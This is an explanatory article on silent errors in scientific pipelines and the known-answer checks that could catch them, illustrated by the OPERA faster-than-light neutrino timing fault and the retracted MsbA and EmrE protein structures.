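# Silent analysis errors in published science and the known-answer checks that would have caught them

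## What a silent error is and how to tell whether a check would have caught it

Most scientific results now depend on computers. An instrument or a survey produces raw numbers, programs convert and clean them, and a final calculation produces the result reported in the paper. This whole chain of instruments, files, programs and calculations is called a *pipeline*. A supermarket checkout is a small pipeline in which a scanner reads the barcode, a database supplies the price, and the till adds up the bill.

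A *silent error* is a mistake that produces a plausible but wrong result without a crash or warning. If a clerk enters last month's price for apples in the shop's database, the customer gets an ordinary-looking receipt for the wrong amount. In science, a badly connected optical cable made neutrinos appear to travel faster than light in the OPERA experiment. A program that reversed a sign led biologists to a wrong structure for the protein MsbA. A spreadsheet formula that left out several countries distorted Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's figures on government debt and growth.

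Loud errors are very common but a lesser problem than silent ones, because whoever runs the code knows at once that something is wrong. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 files of code in the statistics language R that researchers had deposited in a public archive, and 74% failed to complete.

### Fraud, choices of method and chance

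A result can also be wrong or doubtful for reasons other than silent error. One is fraud, which is intentional. On the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) allege in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that there is evidence of fraud in an influential 2002 study of procrastination. When someone invents data, a working pipeline will process the numbers correctly, so no test of the software will reveal the fraud.

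A false finding can arise by chance, without misconduct or error. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty tests of an effect that does not exist comes out "significant". Repeating the analysis on new data will usually dispel a chance finding, but if the pipeline is faulty, the same error tends to come back.

Disputed choices of method are harder to separate from mistakes. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Pörtner, forthcoming) reports on 146 teams that estimated the same causal effect. Their central estimates broadly agreed, but the spread between teams was often as large as the sampling uncertainty. Much of that spread reflects defensible decisions about how to prepare data, but some does not. When the organisers imposed a common research design, agreement fell, partly because teams failed to follow it.

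Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, tried to separate mistakes from differences of procedure case by case. They asked 85 teams to reproduce the numbers in a published study of immigration and support for social policy, and then read the teams' code. In 24 teams they found 29 mistakes, steps that nobody had meant to take, such as swapping the survey years 1996 and 2006 or copying a line of code and forgetting to change the variable's name. In 39 teams they found 62 differences of procedure. Some teams, for example, counted people who help in a family business as outside the labour force, where the original study had counted them as part-time workers. Another 22 instances could have been either. The practical test is whether the analyst would want to change the line of code on seeing it again, but an outsider cannot always tell.

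### Known-answer checks

In a *known-answer check*, the analyst runs the pipeline on an input whose correct result is already known and compares the output with that result. For example, you can check a kitchen scale by weighing a sealed one-kilogram bag of sugar. The practice has a long history in encryption software, for which the US standards agency NIST publishes "Known Answer Test" data. NIST cautions that trying out these examples does not replace full validation, and this holds well beyond encryption.

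In a *positive control*, the input contains a known effect that the pipeline should find, like holding a smouldering match under a smoke alarm that should sound. In a *negative control*, the input contains no effect and the pipeline should find none, just as the alarm should stay quiet in clean air. Neither control can replace the other. For example, an alarm with a dead battery would pass the clean-air test but fail the match test.

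Medical researchers use negative controls mainly to look for flaws in a study's design. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* describes choosing an outcome that the treatment cannot plausibly affect, so that any link between the two in the data must come from bias. Economists and political scientists use a similar method called a "placebo test", as *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes. A negative control can show no link even when a study is biased, because two opposite biases may cancel, according to *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*. Two coding mistakes can cancel in the same way. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, asks researchers to state beforehand which bias they are looking for and in which direction it should push the result.

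The *entry point* is the place in the pipeline where the known input goes in, and the check cannot reveal any fault before it. Similarly, a smoke alarm's test button that only sounds the horn doesn't test the smoke sensor. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on independent teams that tried to regenerate the published numbers of 64 psychology articles. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles from the final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. Missing files explain part of the gap, since raw data were fully available for fewer than half of the articles. But cleaning, exclusions and variable construction all happen between the raw data and the final dataset, so a check with its entry point at the final dataset would miss any errors in those steps.

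*Tolerance* is the difference from the known answer that the analyst accepts as agreement, and the analyst has to set it before running the check. The choice can change how many results count as reproduced. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) re-ran analyses from 145 papers and reproduced 52.6% of them exactly. They reproduced 72.1% under a looser standard, also set beforehand, that accepted results within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value.

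A check is *sensitive* to a fault if the fault changes the check's output by more than the tolerance. Suppose the kitchen scale reads 2% too heavy. The bag of sugar then shows 1,020 grams, which is outside the ten-gram tolerance, so the cook discovers the fault. If the cook used a 100-gram bar of chocolate instead, it would show 102 grams and the scale would pass, because the error is within the tolerance.

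A check is *independent* if its expected answer comes from somewhere other than the code, data or assumption under test. If a cook measures out a kilogram of sugar on a kitchen scale, weighing it again on the same scale will give one kilogram even if the scale is wrong. Re-running an author's own code has the same weakness, because it repeats any mistakes in the code.

### Four questions for any published error

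Whether a particular check would have exposed a particular fault comes down to four questions.

1. Does the known input enter before the fault?
2. Does the fault change the output for that input?
3. Is the change larger than the tolerance?
4. Does the expected answer come from a source independent of the fault?

One "no" is enough to make a passing check worthless as evidence against that fault.

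Software testers have a similar scheme. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) lists three conditions for a fault to cause a visible failure: the program must reach the faulty line, its internal state must become incorrect there, and the incorrect state must carry through to the output. Lecture slides from George Mason University add that the tester must look at the part of the output that is wrong. Neither list includes independence. Testers usually have a specification that defines the right answer, which a scientist measuring something for the first time does not have.

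People most easily overlook whether the fault changes the output for the chosen input. Suppose a pipeline should report the average size of a set of differences, ignoring their direction, and a fault reverses every sign.

- Correct differences +2, −3, +4: average size (2 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 3.
- Reversed differences −2, +3, −4: average size (2 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 3.

The known input enters before the fault and the fault corrupts every number, yet the check passes with a perfect score. Comparing the ordinary average would have exposed the reversal here, since it changes from +1 to −1, but with differences of +2 and −2 the ordinary average is zero both ways. Errors can go undetected like this when a step discards information. Abou Assi and colleagues describe a way to measure this, which is to divide the number of possible inputs to a step by the number of possible outputs. A step that discards nothing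 scores 1. Taking the absolute value of a whole number from −4 to 4 turns nine possible inputs into five possible outputs, so it scores 1.8.

Sometimes the faulty line still produces the right result for the chosen input. Abou Assi and colleagues give the example of a short program that should return the middle of three numbers but in one place picks the second number instead of the first. Given 3, 3 and 5, it runs the faulty line and correctly returns 3, because the first two numbers are equal. Given 2, 1 and 3, it returns 1 instead of 2.

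Such accidents are normal in software. The same researchers examined 395 real faults that programmers had later repaired, and added code to record when each fault corrupted the program's state. For every test that failed, there were about 38 others in which a fault corrupted the state but the test still passed. This happened more often in tests that exercised large parts of a program than in tests of small parts. A known input that goes in at the instrument covers all the later steps, but the effect of a fault then has to survive the remaining steps to show in the final table, so a second comparison on an intermediate value is often worthwhile.

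### How strong is a claim made in hindsight?

Once a mistake is public, it is easy to claim that a check would have caught it. Such claims come in three strengths. The strongest rests on a test that someone has run, either on the faulty pipeline itself or on a copy with a *planted fault*, a mistake that a tester adds on purpose to see whether a check detects it. The next rests on a calculation that shows, without running the check, that it would have detected the error, as with the reversed signs above. The weakest rests on a judgement that a competent person would have tried the check and noticed the discrepancy.

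There is good reason to distrust judgements made in hindsight about whether a check would have caught an error. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports an experiment built into a test that the World Bank used to recruit research staff. Candidates analysed invented data from a school programme in which 99 stood for a missing test score, as the accompanying data dictionary stated. Leaving the 99s in produced a clear effect, randomly assigned to be positive or negative, while removing them produced an effect close to zero. All the candidates had seen earlier studies with positive effects, so a positive result looked normal. Among those who had just shown they could run a regression and for whom the mistake produced a positive effect, only 7.8% spotted the problem at the first opportunity, although almost anybody would say afterwards that a glance at the data dictionary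 would have been enough.

### How common coding errors are in published work

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, published in 2022 and 2023 by leading journals with data-sharing rules. Independent teams worked from the authors' own data and code for 13 days on average, and could regenerate the published results about 85% of the time. They still found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles (26% in economics and 16% in political science). Many of these errors did not change the conclusions. The serious ones included large-scale duplication of observations and treatment labels that were wrong for many or all of the observations.

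A quarter is probably too low, because the teams may have missed errors. Only about 30% of the articles came with both raw data and the code that cleaned them, so the teams could not have found most mistakes made early in the pipeline. Twenty-three teams rewrote the analysis in different software, which is a more independent check than re-running the original code. Three of them found major differences and ten found minor ones. The sample is not random, because most teams chose which paper to check from a shortlist, though only 3.6% said they chose it because they expected the main result to fail.

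The psychology project has a higher figure. Its teams followed a standard protocol and found coding errors in 43.3% of the articles, and a coding error or a reporting inconsistency in about 63%. Of the articles with either kind of problem, 40.5% (roughly a quarter of all the articles) had at least one that could affect the estimates or their interpretation. Some of the problems were not silent, such as code that would not run. It is hard to say whether psychologists make more mistakes than economists or whether the protocol found more of them.

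Other large counts measure discrepancies, which are mismatches between a recomputed result and a printed one and need not involve a coding error. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to work through 4,452 sets of published data and code, and the model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Breznau and colleagues point out that the statistics programs R and Stata round a final 5 differently, which alone can prevent an exact match. Miske and colleagues stress that neither a failed nor a successful reproduction settles whether a finding is right.

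Any such rate also depends on who is looking for errors and with what tools, and the tools are changing fast. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the share of errors AI systems detected in policy research, on a purpose-built benchmark, rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months. As these tools spread, counts of errors in published papers may well rise even if researchers have not become more careless.

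### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

Well-known errors are a poor guide to how often each kind of mistake occurs, because they are only the ones somebody found. *Best Practices in Statistical Computing* (2021) cites an analysis of 423 retraction notices in which 18.9% involved errors in code or data, but that figure also leaves out papers whose mistakes nobody noticed.

People also tend to search harder when a result surprises them. In Ferman and Finamor's experiment, an unexpected negative effect raised the chance of spotting the 99s by about 1.4 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms. The evidence is thin, because the pooled estimate is of borderline statistical significance and the preplanned comparison was too imprecise to settle the matter alone. If the pattern holds, mistakes that confirm what a field already believes will be under-represented among the known cases. Ferman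 and Finamor worry particularly about placebo tests, where the expected answer is "no effect", because a coding error that produces a null looks like a passed test and the researcher doesn't look further.

Finally, an outsider can find an error only if there is something to examine, such as the data. Miske and colleagues drew 600 papers at random from 62 journals and found that the authors' data were available for 146.

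## Checking the measuring instrument: the OPERA neutrino timing error

Most pipelines begin with an instrument, and an error there passes into all the later calculations. One of the best-documented examples comes from OPERA, a detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in central Italy. OPERA recorded neutrinos, nearly massless particles that mostly pass through rock, arriving from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 km away. Physicists had built OPERA to see whether neutrinos change from one type to another on the way, but it could also measure their speed.

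In 2011 the OPERA team reported that neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. A nanosecond is a billionth of a second, in which light travels about 30 cm. The main cause was a badly connected optical fibre, and a second fault, in a clock, partly offset the error.

### How OPERA timed the neutrinos

You need a distance and a time to find a speed. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) gives the surveyed distance from a beam monitor at CERN to the detector as 731,278 m, give or take 20 cm. Light would cover that distance in 2,439,281 ns, and an error of 20 cm would change that time by less than 1 ns.

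The time was harder to measure because the start and finish were in different countries, each with its own clock. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target, and the beam monitor recorded the protons as they passed. Plastic strips in OPERA gave off light when a neutrino struck something in or near the detector. Both laboratories used GPS receivers, steadied by atomic clocks, to synchronize their records. Swiss metrologists calibrated this link in 2008, and in 2011 German metrologists found that the two ends differed by only 2.3 ns, which the team corrected for.

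GPS signals could not reach the OPERA detector under a mountain, so a clock on the surface sent a pulse of light every millisecond down an 8.3 km optical fibre to the detector's master clock. The pulse took about 41,000 ns to arrive, and the physicists had to add this delay when they calculated the time. Between pulses, an electronic oscillator kept the time, and the detector's fine time counter reset to zero every 0.6 seconds.

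The team could not match each neutrino to a particular proton, because CERN sent the protons in bursts lasting 10,500 ns. Instead, they added up the recorded shapes of the bursts and slid the arrival times of 15,223 neutrino events along the total until the two patterns fitted best. This gave the quantity they reported:

δt = (travel time of light) − (travel time of the neutrinos)

A positive δt means that the neutrinos arrived early.

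### The 2011 result

The result was δt = 57.8 ± 7.8 (stat.) +8.3/−5.9 (sys.) ns. The statistical uncertainty comes from the limited number of neutrinos, and the systematic uncertainty covers possible errors in the equipment and the method. The neutrinos would have been about 17 metres ahead of light when they reached the detector. Adam and colleagues put the result 6.2 standard deviations from zero, more than the five that particle physicists usually require for a discovery.

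The team had analysed the data blind, deliberately using out-of-date settings from 2006 so that nobody could tell whether the answer looked right. This produced a meaningless 1,043.4 ns. After settling the method and finishing the calibrations, they applied corrections of −985.6 ns and arrived at 57.8 ns. Blinding stops people from steering an analysis towards the answer they expect, but it cannot correct a wrong calibration. The optical fibre delay was among the values the team carried over unchanged from 2006, and they listed its systematic uncertainty as 1 ns.

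The OPERA team wrote that they could not explain the anomaly by any known error, declined to offer a theoretical interpretation, and said they would keep looking for unknown effects. Few physicists believed the result. In *OPERA: What Went Wrong*, an account for general readers, the physicist Strassler (2012) does not recall talking with any serious scientist who thought it was likely to be correct. One reason for doubt was that neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although their energies were much lower than those of OPERA's neutrinos.

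The speed of light was in a sense a known answer, since theory predicted that the neutrinos would travel too close to it for anyone to measure the difference. But the experiment was testing that prediction, so a disagreement did not prove that the equipment was faulty. To find out whether it was, the team needed checks whose expected answers did not depend on the neutrinos' speed.

### Two faults with opposite effects

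The fibre plugged into a small box that turned each flash of light into an electrical pulse for the master clock. The plug was not screwed in properly, so less light got into the box. The box produced its pulse only when the signal had built up to a fixed level, which took longer with less light. In the final version of their paper, Adam and colleagues put the extra delay at 73.2 ns. A pulse still arrived every millisecond, so nothing looked broken. Strassler says the trouble was that the box was very sensitive to exactly how the cable sat, and he objects to the popular description of a "loose wire" because the cable wasn't loose.

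The physicists were adding 40,996 ns for a journey that now took about 41,069 ns. This made OPERA's clock about 73 ns slow, so every neutrino seemed to arrive about 73 ns early.

The oscillator had the opposite effect. It ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, so it gained 124 ns every second. Because the counter restarted every 0.6 seconds, the error grew from zero to 0.6 × 124 = 74 ns and then dropped back to zero. A neutrino therefore seemed up to 74 ns late, depending on how long after a restart it arrived.

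The published figures show roughly how the two faults combined:

- Original result: 57.8 ns early.
- After correcting the fibre alone: 57.8 − 73.2 = −15.4 ns, or 15.4 ns late.
- Final result after correcting both: 6.5 ns early.

The last step is a change of about 22 ns. If no other correction changed between the two versions, this is the average effect of the oscillator. Neutrinos spread evenly over the 0.6-second cycle would have appeared 37 ns late on average, so the detected neutrinos probably tended to arrive in the earlier part of the cycle.

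The full corrected result is 6.5 ± 7.4 (stat.) +8.3/−8.0 (sys.) ns, which is compatible with the speed of light. Correcting only the fibre fault would have given −15.4 ns, which is also compatible given uncertainties of this size. The team would then have had the answer everybody expected and might never have looked at the oscillator. Correcting only the oscillator fault would have increased the anomaly to about 80 ns.

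OPERA disclosed both faults in February 2012. Physics World's *Doubts grow over superluminal-neutrino result* reported that CERN had confirmed the suspicion about the fibre and that new runs would follow in May. OPERA said in a statement, which Strassler reproduced, that the two faults acted in opposite directions, but the team could not yet say by how much.

### The checks that missed the faults

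Before publishing, the team ran a positive control on their statistical method. They simulated 100 sets of neutrino data, shifted the arrival times by a known amount, and ran the same fit they used on the real data. On average the fit recovered the shift to within 0.3 ns, which was good evidence that it worked. But the simulated arrival times never passed through the fibre or the clock, so the check could not have detected a loose fibre plug.

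The team also compared groups within the real data. The results differed by 16.4 ± 15.8 ns between day and night, by 15.6 ± 15.0 ns between summer and the combined spring and autumn data, and by 13.4 ± 26.5 ns between high-energy and low-energy neutrinos. None of these differences is significant. A delay that affects all the data equally cancels when you subtract one group from another, so these comparisons can reveal only errors that vary between the groups. Comparing 2009, 2010 and 2011 did not reveal the error either, because the plug was badly connected in all three years.

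In the most impressive check, the team repeated the measurement with a different beam. In October and November 2011 CERN sent protons in bunches only about 3 ns long and 524 ns apart, so the team could match each neutrino to its bunch and no longer needed the statistical fit. Twenty neutrinos gave an average of 62.1 ± 3.7 ns, in agreement with the original figure.

The repeat measurement ruled out many possible errors in the proton records and in the fit. But the new neutrinos were timed with the same fibre and clock as the old ones, so the agreement between the two results could not show whether either component was faulty. The repeat also made the wrong answer look more precise, because its statistical error was half that of the original. After correction for both faults, the same twenty neutrinos gave a timing difference of −1.9 ± 3.7 ns.

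### A calibration that had gone out of date

The team had originally measured the fibre's delay with care. They used two routes between the surface and the detector, the working path A and a spare fibre B. First they sent a signal down both and measured the difference in arrival times, A − B. Then they sent a signal down A and back up B, which gave the total, A + B. Adding the two results and halving the sum leaves A alone:

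((A − B) + (A + B)) / 2 = A

In July 2006 the measurement gave 40,996 ± 1 ns. The team later carried an atomic clock from one end to the other and got the same result. Adam and colleagues date that second measurement to April 2008 in the 2011 version of their paper, but a later joint paper by OPERA and a neighbouring experiment gives 2007.

Two independent methods had agreed on the delay, but both measurements came before the fault. The error of 1 ns described how well the physicists had measured the fibre at the time and did not allow for later changes to the plug. At CERN, by contrast, the team measured the corresponding delay three times in two years and monitored it continuously from July 2011. It varied by no more than 0.4 ns.

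Nobody remeasured the fibre at Gran Sasso until December 2011. According to Strassler's *OPERA's Timing Issue Confirmed?* (2012), which draws on the physicists' workshop talks, they spent September to November checking the analysis, the statistics and the effects of relativity. They began to look seriously at the timing equipment only after the repeat with short bunches, and then found the problem very quickly. A reader's comment on the same page, based on the workshop slides, adds that they measured the extra delay between 6 and 8 December, and that the delay returned to its 2006 value when they screwed the plug in fully on 13 December. The reader also quotes a report in *Science*, based on unnamed sources, that OPERA's management had resisted rechecking the measurement before submitting the paper in November.

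Finding the bad connection did not yet explain the anomaly. If somebody had knocked the plug in November 2011, the fault could not have affected neutrinos recorded in 2009 and 2010. To find out when the delay had changed, the physicists needed a record of OPERA's clock from earlier years.

### A comparison with a neighbouring detector

Another experiment in the same laboratory provided such a record. The Large Volume Detector (LVD) contains 1,000 tonnes of liquid that gives off light when particles pass through it, and physicists have used it since 1992 to look for neutrinos from exploding stars. It stands about 160 metres from OPERA and has its own clocks.

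Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce muons, which are particles similar to electrons but heavier. The rock above the laboratory stops most of them, but the mountain is thinner toward the city of Teramo, and some muons come in almost horizontally from that direction. A few of these cross OPERA and then LVD. They travel at nearly the speed of light, so the trip between the two detectors always takes about the same time.

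The check is like comparing the clocks at two railway stations using a non-stop train that always takes ten minutes. If the difference between the recorded departure and arrival times suddenly goes from ten minutes to eleven, one of the clocks has changed. In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) found 306 suitable muons in about 1,200 days when both the OPERA and LVD detectors were running. For each muon, they subtracted OPERA's time from LVD's after correcting for the oscillator.

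| Period | Muons | Average difference (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 |
| June–November 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

The difference rose during 2008, stayed level for more than three years, and fell back after the team tightened the plug. Agafonova and colleagues averaged the first three periods together with the last, getting 595 ± 8 ns, and averaged the other four, getting 668 ± 4 ns. This gives a shift of −73 ± 9 ns for August 2008 to December 2011, where the minus sign means that OPERA's clock was slow.

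The agreement with the 73.2 ns measured in the fibre is partly luck. The average for May to August 2008 lies between the low and high values, which suggests that the delay changed during those months. They are nevertheless counted in the good period. Leaving them out lowers that period's average to about 577 ns and increases the shift to about 91 ± 9 ns, two standard errors more than the fibre delay. The clock still undoubtedly shifted, but the muon data determine the size of the shift less precisely than the headline figure suggests.

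The muons also revealed the oscillator fault. They arrive at random moments in the 0.6-second cycle, so the physicists could plot the time difference against position in the cycle. The difference drifted by 114 ± 14 ns per second, which agrees with the 124 ns per second they measured directly.

### What the muon comparison can and cannot detect

The comparison can detect a change in OPERA's timing, but not an error that was there from the start. Light takes about 540 ns to travel the 162 metres between the points where the detectors registered the muons, but the measured difference was already 577 ns in 2007. At least part of the gap is probably a delay inside LVD that Agafonova and colleagues left out because it never changed. If the plug had been badly connected from the first day, the table would have shown a steady difference of about 670 ns, with no change to suggest a fault.

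A fault in either clock could change the difference. Agafonova and colleagues compared the separate clocks in LVD's three sections and found them stable relative to one another, but this comparison would not detect a fault in the master clock that fed all three. The better evidence that OPERA's timing was at fault is that the shift disappeared after the OPERA team repaired the connection.

On the other hand, the comparison is independent of almost everything else in the neutrino measurement. It does not use CERN's clocks, the distance from CERN or the speed of neutrinos, so it could not have found an error in the equipment at CERN or in the survey.

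### How soon the muons could have exposed the fault

Before the oscillator correction, the time differences of single muons had a spread of about 74 ns. The standard error of their average is the spread divided by the square root of the number of muons, so it is 74/√100 = 7.4 ns for 100 muons and 74/√25 = 14.8 ns for 25 muons.

Detecting a change means comparing two averages, each with its own error. The baseline is the 32 muons detected by the end of April 2008, whose average has a standard error of 74/√32 = 13.1 ns. The last four months of 2008 added 25 more, whose average has a standard error of 74/√25 = 14.8 ns. The standard error of the difference is √(13.1² + 14.8²) = 19.8 ns, so a shift of 73 ns would be 3.7 standard errors. The measured shift was 89 ns, or 4.5 standard errors.

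The physicists could therefore have seen the fault by the end of 2008, before any of the neutrinos in the 2011 paper were recorded. An automatic alarm set at three standard errors might have gone off even sooner. It would have had an even chance of going off once the detectors had recorded about 13 muons after the change, which takes roughly seven weeks of joint running at the observed rate of 0.27 muons a day. The detectors were not always running together, and they collected between about 50 and 100 muons a year.

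Smaller faults would have taken far longer to find. Detecting a 10 ns shift at three standard errors would take about 1,000 muons before the change and 1,000 after it, or ten years of data on each side even at 100 muons a year. Correcting for the oscillator narrows the spread to about 50 ns and roughly halves these numbers. The muons could reveal a large fault in the fibre but could not replace a direct measurement accurate to 1 ns.

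In hindsight, the muons could almost certainly have revealed the fault, because physicists ran the comparison on the faulty experiment itself. It is much less certain that anybody would have thought of doing it in 2008. The muons were already known. *Time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Zichichi, 2012) reports that LVD discovered the thin part of the mountain in 1997 and that about 100 muons a year come through it. But the two teams first looked for particles that reached both detectors because they wanted to study large cosmic-ray showers. Strassler asks why OPERA did not make the comparison before announcing its result, and whether anyone had even thought of it.

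Remeasuring the fibre on a schedule would have been an easier check to think of. The fault was 73 times as large as the error of that measurement, so a single remeasurement at any time after the summer of 2008 should have revealed it.

### ICARUS and the 2012 measurement

ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, timed neutrinos from the same short bunches that OPERA used in late 2011. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported δt = 0.3 ± 4.9 (stat.) ± 9.0 (sys.) ns from seven events. This result showed no sign of faster-than-light travel and differed by about 62 ns from OPERA's result with the same beam.

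ICARUS and OPERA shared the timing equipment at CERN, the GPS link and the survey of the distance, so they were not fully independent. But ICARUS received its time signal underground over a separate path. Its physicists calibrated that path in December 2011, only weeks after taking the data, using much the same method as OPERA had in 2006. A fault in the shared equipment would have shifted both results, so the disagreement pointed to a problem in the parts they did not share. If the results had agreed, the shared parts would still have needed checking.

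ICARUS also had a timing fault, but it was easy to notice. At the start of its run, a signal that alerted the detector to incoming neutrinos was off by 2 milliseconds, and the detector recorded no usable neutrino data for the first four days. OPERA's error was about 27,000 times smaller, and its detector kept recording neutrinos as usual.

In May 2012 CERN provided two more weeks of short bunches. OPERA replaced the box at the end of the fibre with a faster one and now monitored both the fibre's delay and the oscillator's frequency. The team also sent pulses from the laboratory's atomic clock through the detector's electronics to measure the delays there. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS*, reported that the neutrinos' arrival time differed from that expected at the speed of light by 0.6 ± 0.4 (stat.) ± 3.0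 (sys.) ns.

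## Checking file conversion and signs: the retracted MsbA and EmrE protein structures

A program often converts an instrument's data into the format that the next program reads. A mistake in this conversion can swap two values or reverse a sign and still leave every number plausible, as happened with a sign error in a satellite temperature record. The best-known case in biology comes from Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute in California, which published five papers between 2001 and 2005 on the structures of two bacterial proteins, MsbA and EmrE.

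Both proteins are pumps in the cell membrane. MsbA moves fatty molecules across it, and EmrE expels drugs that would harm the bacterium. Similar pumps contribute to antibiotic resistance and the failure of cancer treatments, so the structures attracted much attention. A commentary on the first structure, *A snapshot of nature's favorite pump* (2001), welcomed it as the first detailed model of the part of such a pump that crosses the membrane. One of the later papers, *X-ray structure of the EmrE multidrug transporter in complex with a substrate* (2005), proposed how EmrE works.

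All five structures were wrong. In a *Retraction* (2006) dated 22 December, Chang and five colleagues withdrew the three papers published in *Science*, and the other two retractions followed in 2007. By then, other researchers had cited the five papers 729 times, according to Gawrylewski's news report in *The Scientist*, *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

### How X-rays reveal the shape of a protein

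To find the structure of a protein, biologists grow a crystal from a huge number of copies of it and shine X-rays through the crystal. The crystal scatters the X-rays into thousands of beams, called reflections, each of which makes a spot on a detector. Three whole numbers (h, k, l) identify each reflection. The detector measures each reflection's intensity, and the square root of the intensity gives the amplitude, or height, of the wave.

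A computer then adds up one wave for each reflection to make an electron-density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the protein's electrons are. It needs each wave's amplitude and phase (the position of the wave's crests, given as an angle), but the detector does not record phases. In a review, Hendrickson describes anomalous scattering as a powerful solution to this problem.

The method depends on reflections coming in pairs. The partner of (h, k, l) is (−h, −k, −l), roughly the beam you would get by shining the X-rays through the crystal from behind. The partners are normally equally strong, but heavy atoms such as osmium or selenium scatter X-rays of certain wavelengths slightly out of step with the other atoms, which makes the partners slightly unequal. The *anomalous difference* is the amplitude of (h, k, l) minus that of (−h, −k, −l).

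Crystallographers therefore add heavy atoms to the protein. They locate these atoms from the sizes of the anomalous differences, then calculate the phases for the whole protein from the atoms' positions and the signs of the differences.

The signs matter because a protein, like a glove, differs from its mirror image. A crystal of the mirror-image protein would give the same pairs of intensities, but with the two values in each pair swapped. Nothing else in the X-ray data distinguishes the protein from its mirror image.

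### The swapped pairs

Chang's group used an in-house program to convert intensities to amplitudes. It calculated the square roots correctly but stored each one under the partner's label. For a pair with intensities of 10,000 and 8,100, the results would be:

| | (h, k, l) | (−h, −k, −l) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured intensity | 10,000 | 8,100 | |
| Correct amplitude | 100 | 90 | +10 |
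| Amplitude from the faulty program | 90 | 100 | −10 |

The average amplitude is still 95 and the size of the difference is still 10. The program swapped every pair, so the finished file was the one a crystal of the mirror-image protein would have produced.

Outsiders had little chance of spotting the program. On a mailing list for users of the crystallography software CCP4, Dima noted that the 2001 paper named only standard data-processing packages. He also quoted a *Science* report that Chang had inherited the program from another laboratory. Chang told Gawrylewski that about ten lines of code caused the error, and that he had not questioned the program's output at the time.

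### Matthews's objection

The crystallographer B. W. Matthews objected in 2007 that the program's reversal of the signs does not by itself explain the reversed structure, because swapping the pairs does not in general invert a structure. If the heavy atoms are in their true positions, the swapped signs give a map that nobody can interpret, so the error should have been obvious.

Crystallographers locate the heavy atoms from the sizes of the differences, which fit the true arrangement and its mirror image equally well. They try both and keep the one whose map looks like a protein. In *What happens when the signs of anomalous differences … are inverted?*, Wang, Wlodawer and Dauter (2007) worked out the result in each case. The third column below shows what happens to a wave whose true phase is 50°.

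| Signs of the differences | Heavy atoms | Phase | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True positions | 50° | True structure |
| Correct | Mirrored | 180° − 50° = 130° | Mirror image in negative |
| Swapped | True positions | 180° + 50° = 230° | True structure in negative |
| Swapped | Mirrored | −50° | Mirror image |

Adding 180° to a phase puts a crest where there should be a trough. If this happens to every wave, the protein appears in the map as negative density. The next processing step removes negative density, so only noise remains. Changing the sign of a phase, for example from 50° to −50°, reflects the wave. If this happens to every wave, the map clearly shows the protein's mirror image.

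A crystallographer who tries both arrangements of the heavy atoms will keep the one that gives a readable map and reject the one that gives noise. With correct data, the true arrangement is kept, but with swapped data, the mirrored one is. This routine step therefore hid an error that would otherwise have been obvious. Jeffrey's *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (2009) replies to Matthews that swapped signs alone do usually give an unreadable map, but that swapped signs combined with mirrored heavy atoms give a readable one.

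Wang and colleagues have a simpler explanation for the first MsbA crystal. Each repeating unit had two osmium atoms, and two identical points look the same after inversion through their midpoint. There was therefore no mirrored arrangement to choose, and the swap alone was enough to invert the map. This explanation assumes that the two osmium positions were about equally occupied. Jeffrey's explanation does not require any special arrangement of the atoms.

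### Jeffrey's tests with a planted fault

Jeffrey, a crystallographer at Princeton, tested how far an analysis could get with the signs reversed. He used data from two proteins whose structures he and his colleagues had already solved. One was part of a protein called MC159, with data at a resolution of 1.8 ångströms (Å), and the other was a membrane enzyme called S2P, with data at 3.8 Å. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and a smaller number means a sharper picture.

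He wrote a simple program that reversed every anomalous difference and left the rest of the data unchanged. Then he ran the original and reversed data through the same standard software. Each cell below gives the pseudo-free correlation, one of the scores crystallographers use to judge their phases, for both versions of the data.

| Protein | Heavy-atom arrangement that gave a readable map | Its mirror image |
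|---|---|---|
| MC159 (1.8 Å) | 73.5% and 73.6% | 53.0% and 57.8% |
| S2P (3.8 Å) | 64.8% and 64.3% | 60.4% and 59.0% |

Within each version of the data, the score favoured the arrangement that gave a readable map, by 16 to 20 percentage points for MC159 and by 4 to 5 points for S2P. But the best scores for the original and reversed data differed by at most half a point, so nobody could have used them to tell which data were faulty.

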